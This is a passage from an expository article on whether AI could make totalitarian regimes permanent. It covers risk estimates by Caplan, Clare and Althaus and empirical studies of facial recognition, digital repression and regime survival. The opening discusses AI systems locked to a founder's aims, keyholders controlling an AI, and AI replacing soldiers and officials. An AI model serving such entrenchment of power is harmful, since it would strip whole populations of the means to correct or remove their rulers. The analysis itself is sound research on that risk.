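Mistakes matter less for a regime without rivals, because nobody would be waiting to exploit them. Caplan even thought stagnation would help such a regime, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid dangerous change". But a government that had stopped learning might not survive a threat that doesn't come from enemies, such as a new crop disease.

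**Fixed aims may not suit new conditions.** The founder of the Ming abolished the post of chancellor in 1380 and left written instructions that his descendants must never restore it. The instructions survived, but someone still had to do the work, and later emperors came to rely on grand secretaries. By the time of Zhang Juzheng, the senior grand secretary was a chief minister in all but name. An AI system would also face situations its makers hadn't foreseen. If they let it interpret its instructions freely, its conduct could drift even though the text stayed the same. If they didn't, it might keep enforcing rules that had become absurd or dangerous.

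A regime could keep a sealed copy of the original AI system and restart it from time to time to judge whether the working systems had drifted. This would catch gradual drift, because the sealed copy wouldn't have changed. It would be less useful in completely new conditions, which the old copy might not be able to judge sensibly.

**A few human keyholders could turn on each other.** Until the founder hands over control for good, some person or group must be able to give the AI orders. Suppose five people hold keys and the AI obeys any three of them. A keyholder plotting to take over needs only two allies, while a traditional plotter needed some army units to join him and the rest to stay silent. The keyholders would also have Svolik's problem in an extreme form, because no court or army could enforce their agreement. If one person holds the only key, nobody can outvote him, but his death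 or capture puts the regime at risk.

The founder could prevent such quarrels by destroying the keys, so that nobody could change the system's aims. But then he couldn't change them either, even if he changed his mind or found a mistake in his instructions. Few dictators have willingly given up that much control, though a dying one might.

These objections cast doubt on a regime lasting millions of years, but much less on one lasting several centuries. The invented regime with an annual hazard of 0.04 percent would have a 67 percent chance of reaching 1,000 years and only about a 2 percent chance of reaching 10,000. For many purposes the shorter period is bad enough. Ord argued that a dystopia can count as an existential catastrophe even if it eventually ends, as long as it leaves humanity with almost no chance of recovering what was lost.

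### How likely the writers think it is

Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next 1,000 years, and then last for at least another 1,000, at 5 percent. He also said how the figure would change if he knew more about the future:

| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No further information | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to choose | 3% |
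| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The number of countries affects Caplan's estimate far more than the technology does. If the last two rows were the only possibilities, his overall figure of 5 percent would imply about a one-in-five chance of a single world government within 1,000 years. Someone who thinks world government is much less likely than that should lower the 5 percent, unless they also think AI offers a route to world domination that Caplan dismissed. Caplan called his estimate guesswork and gave numbers mainly to make disagreements clearer.

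Clare made a rough calculation for about the next century. He put the chance that technology will make entrenchment possible at 25 percent, the chance that a leader or group will then try it at 25 percent, and the chance that they will succeed at 5 percent. Multiplied together, these give about a 0.3 percent chance of successful entrenchment, or roughly 1 in 330.

Clare's three numbers multiply to 0.003, or about 1 in 330, which is the figure the profile gave by September 2025. Other writers have quoted his estimate as about 1 in 30,000. They may have misread 0.003 as 0.003 percent.

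Clare's estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. If the three chances were 50, 50 and 20 percent, the result would be 5 percent, and if they were 10, 10 and 1 percent, it would be 0.01 percent. He set the last one low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. If that expectation made other countries less careful, the figure would be too low.

An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile called the risk "much lower" than Caplan's estimate, arguing that most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be perpetual. But Caplan's estimate was for a totalitarian regime lasting only 1,000 years, and he allowed ten centuries for it to appear. Spread evenly, his 5 percent is about 0.5 percent per century, not far from Clare's 0.3 percent. The figures are close partly by coincidence, because Caplan was thinking of world government and Clare mostly of AI.

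David Althaus, who has written with Tobias Baumann on the danger of malevolent leaders, largely agrees with Clare that one totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or most of humanity's future. But he thinks it considerably more likely, perhaps above 1 percent, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a substantial part of that future indefinitely and cause enormous suffering.

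Althaus also doubts that other countries would unite against such a regime, because autocracies often help one another. Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s, and he sees a loose alliance today between Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. He estimates that autocracies produce perhaps 20 to 25 percent of the world's output, so a naive projection would give them a similar share of the future. That projection assumes they don't reform, but the Soviet Union and China both did after their most brutal rulers died. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI could take a dead ruler's place.

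## What evidence there is on AI and regime survival

Police forces have been buying facial recognition on a large scale for only about ten years, too short a time to show that any regime has become permanent. A regime with a 4 percent chance of falling each year has a two-in-three chance of surviving ten years, so a decade of survival is weak evidence that it could last 1,000. Researchers have studied narrower questions, and their results bear on three different claims: that AI reduces protest, that it lengthens a regime's life, and that it could end turnover altogether. These claims need separate evidence, because a regime that prevents every protest can still fall to a coup, and one that lasts twice as long still ends.

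### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined two sets of Chinese records. The first covers 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, from a database that software compiles from news articles. The second covers almost 3 million government contracts, including 28,023 that police and other security agencies signed with makers of facial-recognition software.

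Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area between a province and a county in size) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events in a quarter, security agencies signed about 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7.

This makes it hard to measure whether the technology works, because the places that buy the most of it are also the places with the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues got round the problem with the weather, which affects whether people come out to protest but which nobody chooses. They gave a statistical procedure 18 weather variables, such as thunder and visibility, and it picked the combinations that best predicted unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether favourable weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. In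 simplified form, their equation was

unrest = b₁ × AI + b₂ × weather + b₃ × (AI × weather)

Here AI is the stock of facial recognition that security agencies had bought by the previous quarter, and weather is how much conditions favoured unrest. The full version also allows for permanent differences between prefectures and for changes that affected the whole country. With all variables measured in standard deviations, b₂ was 0.92 and b₃ was −0.23. Weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest therefore raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average stock of AI, but by only 0.69, a quarter less, in one whose stock was one standard deviation above average.

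Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by more than half. Cameras without facial recognition made no difference. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies had no reliable effect either, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology.

The evidence that facial recognition reduces unrest is good but not conclusive. In two of the four versions of the main test, b₃ was significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that if AI had no effect, a result this strong could still appear by chance up to one time in ten. Also, although the weather was close to random, prefectures chose whether to buy AI, and those that did may also have recruited informants or taken other precautions.

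In average weather, more AI was associated with almost no difference in unrest (b₁ = −0.008). Prefectures with more AI and cameras together had more unrest in average weather, probably because police buy both where they expect trouble. The study is therefore better evidence that facial recognition limits outbreaks when conditions favour them than that it lowers the usual level of discontent.

Only a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. Few of these events can have endangered the Communist Party. Beraja and colleagues write that they don't think China's stability comes mainly from AI, at least so far.

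*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, may explain why cameras did so little by themselves. It attributes the conflict among earlier findings on surveillance and protest partly to researchers treating different technologies as one. People who notice a camera restrain themselves or move out of its view, while facial recognition lets the police identify organisers and stop them before a protest grows.

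Surveillance could also encourage dissent. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* models a government that doesn't know how unhappy people are and must decide whether to repress them. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which frightens them. But if they have public information of their own, surveillance can also give them an opportunity to coordinate. In the model, surveillance can therefore either reduce or increase dissent, and only data can settle which is more common.

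### Protest in other autocracies

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) looked beyond China in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*. They built an index from experts' ratings of how far each government monitored, censored or shut down social media, filtered or shut down the internet, and promoted social media it controlled. They compared each autocracy with itself across the years 2001 to 2017.

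In an average year, 58 percent of autocracies faced at least one protest. A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of a protest by 4 to 6 percentage points. The effect is modest, and much of it has nothing to do with AI, since a government can cut off the internet without AI. The experts might also have rated a regime as more repressive because they saw little protest there, although Frantz and colleagues reduced this problem by using the previous year's rating.

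Cambodia shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of digital repression on protests. After a disputed election in 2013, the government blocked Facebook for a time and set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch for opposition online. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used violence against demonstrators, and in 2017 a court dissolved the main opposition party.

### What governments do with the information

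In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), Xu studied the Golden Shield, a Chinese police project that linked databases of residents with identity checks at stations and hotels, internet monitoring and, later, street cameras. In Xu's theory, a ruler who can't tell determined opponents from people with milder complaints spends money on everyone, so that the moderates stay at home and the determined few can't gather a crowd. Once surveillance identifies the determined few, he can arrest them and spend less on the rest.

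The police completed the system at different times in different places, so Xu could compare how counties changed after they got it with how others changed over the same years. He found that:

- Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 3.6 to 11.6 percent more in counties where the first phase was complete by 2005.
- Counties that tried out the camera systems in the second phase detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year each. The average was 0.13, so the number almost doubled.
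- Spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly. For every extra yuan that went to security, these counties fell about 1.6 yuan behind the others on welfare, schools and farming together.

The ministry had praised the work of the police in the roughly 40 prefectures that finished the first phase early. Energetic police forces might have spent more anyway, but before 2005 spending in these places had followed much the same path as elsewhere. The difference in prisoners had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents by then, or that people may have learned to hide.

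Frantz and colleagues found that, across autocracies, increases in digital repression went together with more torture and political killing. Knowing whom to target seems to make governments more willing to use violence.

Xu's results suggest that surveillance weakens correction, because a ruler who can find his most dangerous opponents has less need to satisfy everyone else. But Xu did not measure protest or regime survival.

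### Whether digital repression lengthens a regime's life

The same three political scientists made a bolder claim in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, where they connected digital tools with longer-lasting dictatorships. Democracy Digest quotes their figures, which show that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has ruled for nearly 25 years since then.

Dictatorships would probably have started lasting longer even without social media, and much of the increase has a simpler explanation. Coups ended about a third of the regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000 but only 9 percent of those that fell from 2001 to 2017, and short-lived military regimes had become rare.

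Their working paper contains the most direct test of the claim, and its results are weaker. Autocracies had about a 3.7 percent chance of collapsing in a given year. When Frantz and colleagues compared different regimes, a one-unit increase in digital repression was associated with a yearly risk about 1.3 percentage points lower. If that were the true effect, the average regime would last about 42 years instead of 27. But the result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. When they compared each regime with itself over time, the effect was close to zero.

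They also point out that regimes still in power had much higher average levels of digital repression than regimes that fell. Timing explains part of this gap. In their ranking of 89 regimes, 15 of the 20 with the lowest scores had fallen by 2017, compared with only three of the 20 with the highest. But six of those 15 fell in 2000, and ten had fallen by 2005. Digital repression increased everywhere during these years, so a regime that ended in 2000 could not have scored high. Their statistical test accounts for the year, but the comparison of averages doesn't.

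A more serious difficulty is that durable regimes buy more surveillance. Five of the ten highest-scoring regimes, including those of North Korea, China and Saudi Arabia, had already ruled for more than 25 years by 2000. They had reliable police forces and obedient officials before they had any digital tools, and the tools may only reflect that existing control. Comparing each regime with itself over time removes lasting differences between regimes, so the near-zero result deserves more weight than the 1.3 points.

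There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Beraja and colleagues showed that Chinese police buy facial recognition after unrest, and frightened governments elsewhere probably do the same. If a regime increases repression just when it is in most danger, the tools could be helping it and still appear ineffective. The sample also included only 41 regime collapses, between 2001 and 2017, so even a fairly large effect could be hard to detect.

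### Surveillance states that fell

At least six of the 20 regimes that Frantz and colleagues scored highest on digital repression have fallen, three of them after the data end in 2017.

| Regime | Rank in digital repression | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia, 1956–2011 | 3 | The president fled after weeks of protest |
| Iraq, 1979–2003 | 10 | The United States and its allies invaded |
| Sudan, 1989–2019 | 11 | The army removed the president after months of protest |
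| Bangladesh, 2014–2024 | 14 | The prime minister fled after protests that students had started |
| Syria, 1963–2024 | 19 | Rebels captured the capital |
| Egypt, 1952–2011 | 20 | The army took over after mass protests |

Egypt shut down most of the internet for several days in 2011, and Bangladesh did so in 2024, but neither government survived. In Egypt and Sudan, the army's decision mattered most, and surveillance had not made soldiers more willing to defend the president.

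Six falls out of 20 is still fewer than expected. If all 20 regimes had faced the average yearly risk of 3.7 percent until the end of 2024, about 11 would have fallen. This fits the view that these regimes are sturdier than most, but it doesn't show whether surveillance is the reason.

East Germany is an older example of how a large secret police doesn't guarantee a regime's survival. In 1989 its security service, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 regular employees and at least 500,000 informants in a country of about 16 million people, according to the opening of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, which CNAS's *The Digital Dictators* (2020) reproduces. The regime collapsed that year even though the Stasi didn't lack information. The country's leaders were unwilling to shoot large crowds, and the Soviet Union no longer promised to use force on their behalf.

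### Whether censorship misleads the rulers

Fear and censorship distort what a ruler learns about public opinion through surveillance. In their 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay *Spirals of Delusion*, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI could make this worse. Democratic governments learn from elections and a free press when their systems are wrong. An autocrat gets less of this feedback, so software trained on biased records may confirm his beliefs, and he may act on them with more confidence. The essay doesn't measure how often this happens.

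Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts have shown one part of the mechanism. In 2021 they trained the same kind of language software on two Chinese encyclopedias, the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia and the state-censored Baidu Baike. The version trained on Baidu Baike associated democracy with more negative words. The two versions also differed when used to sort news headlines into positive and negative. If an official used such software to gauge public opinion, censorship would distort the results. In their 2023 article *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, they discussed how an autocracy could lessen the problem by using data from freer countries.

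Newer language models have similar gaps. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese. The Chinese models refused to answer more often, gave shorter answers and made more mistakes. The gap narrowed when the questions were less sensitive. Pan and Xu didn't measure how people reacted to the answers, so their study is evidence that governments can build censorship into AI, but not that this censorship keeps a regime in power.

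Rulers can also censor selectively. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that China often leaves complaints about local corruption online, so that the central government can see how its local officials are behaving. This keeps some information flowing, but it works better for exposing mistakes by junior officials than those by the leader.

Predicting who will rebel is harder still. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, accepts that AI makes repression cheaper and more precise in the short run, but describes a "threshold whiplash" in China, where the authorities tighten control and then abruptly loosen it. To see why a government might find it hard to settle on a threshold, suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million would organise a revolt.

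| Setting | Organisers the software finds | Other people it flags | Share of flagged people who are organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 900 | About 100,000 | Less than 1% |
| Strict | 500 | About 1,000 | 33% |

On the sensitive setting, the police would have to investigate or detain 100,000 harmless people, many of whom would have a reason to hate the government. On the strict setting, they would miss half the organisers. More data would improve the results on both settings, but people who know that software is watching them have good reason to stop giving it honest data.

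### How the technology is spreading

Governments that can't develop their own surveillance systems can buy them. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms that won security contracts after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost half. Many of the new products were for commercial customers. These firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest, but they are no more likely to import American AI.

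The Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network reported in March 2026 that at least 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI-enabled surveillance, according to African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*. Nigeria spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million, together more than half the total. The systems typically connect street cameras, number-plate readers and facial recognition to a central control room. Chinese firms and banks supplied or financed much of the equipment. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) reports that governments present these purchases as improvements to public safety.

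Spending alone reveals little about which buyers' governments will keep power. Voters in Senegal rejected the ruling party's candidate in March 2024. Voters in Mauritius, the second-largest spender, threw out their government in a landslide that November, weeks after someone leaked secretly recorded phone calls between politicians, journalists and others. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* argues that dependence on digital control eventually becomes a regime's weak point, and the Mauritian leak shows one way that could happen. But both countries had real elections, and a ruler who falsifies the results could keep his surveillance system and stay in power.

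Purchases are also a poor measure of use. Steven Feldstein, who studies digital repression, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (*How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, 2024) that security agencies often fail to share data with one another, which makes it hard to know how well their systems work, and he wanted independent tests. He also thought that autocracies were increasingly learning methods of control from one another, which could make later buyers more effective than earlier ones.

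Democracies are buying AI systems too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes AI as a technology that extends authoritarian practices, cuts their cost and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, whatever kind of government uses it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, the researchers examined six systems for mass surveillance, predictive policing or information manipulation. One was a network of licence-plate cameras that Flock Safety, a private American company, sells to neighbourhoods and businesses. The researchers chose systems with enough reliable public information, which is reasonable for describing how such systems work, but six selected cases can't show how often these systems change who governs.

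### What evidence of permanence would look like

To make a regime permanent, AI would have to prevent every kind of fall, but the studies so far mostly concern protest. Protests brought down 23 percent of the autocracies that fell between 2001 and 2017, and elections brought down about the same share. At a 3.8 percent yearly risk of falling, the average autocracy would last about 26 years. If AI had prevented every fall through protest and changed nothing else, the risk would have been about 2.9 percent and the average life 34 years. If it had also prevented every fall through an election, the average would have been about 49 years, an ordinary lifespan for a regime by historical standards.

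The nearest thing to evidence about machines replacing people who might refuse orders is a small finding about Chinese police. Beraja and colleagues found that forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This shows some replacement of patrol officers, but not that a government could put down an uprising without human soldiers. No government has yet tried to do so with an army of AI systems.

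Even if such regimes existed, confirming that they were nearly permanent would take a long time. To be 95 percent confident that their yearly risk of falling was below 0.1 percent, researchers would have to observe about 3,000 regime-years without a fall, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 5 percent. With fifty regimes, that would take 60 years. The sample Frantz and colleagues used contains about 1,100 regime-years and 41 falls.

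The small effects measured so far are not strong evidence against the idea that AI could make a regime permanent. They come from facial recognition, internet filters and social-media monitoring, while the argument for permanence is about AI that could do almost all the work of an army and a civil service. A regime with that technology might differ from today's China as much as today's China differs from East Germany.

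Researchers also know very little about whether digital control helps a regime survive the death of its ruler. Since 2005, leaders have died in office in North Korea, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, all among the 20 highest scorers on digital repression, and all three regimes survived. But Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 87 percent of regimes survive a ruler's natural death. At that rate, all three would survive about two times in three even if technology made no difference.
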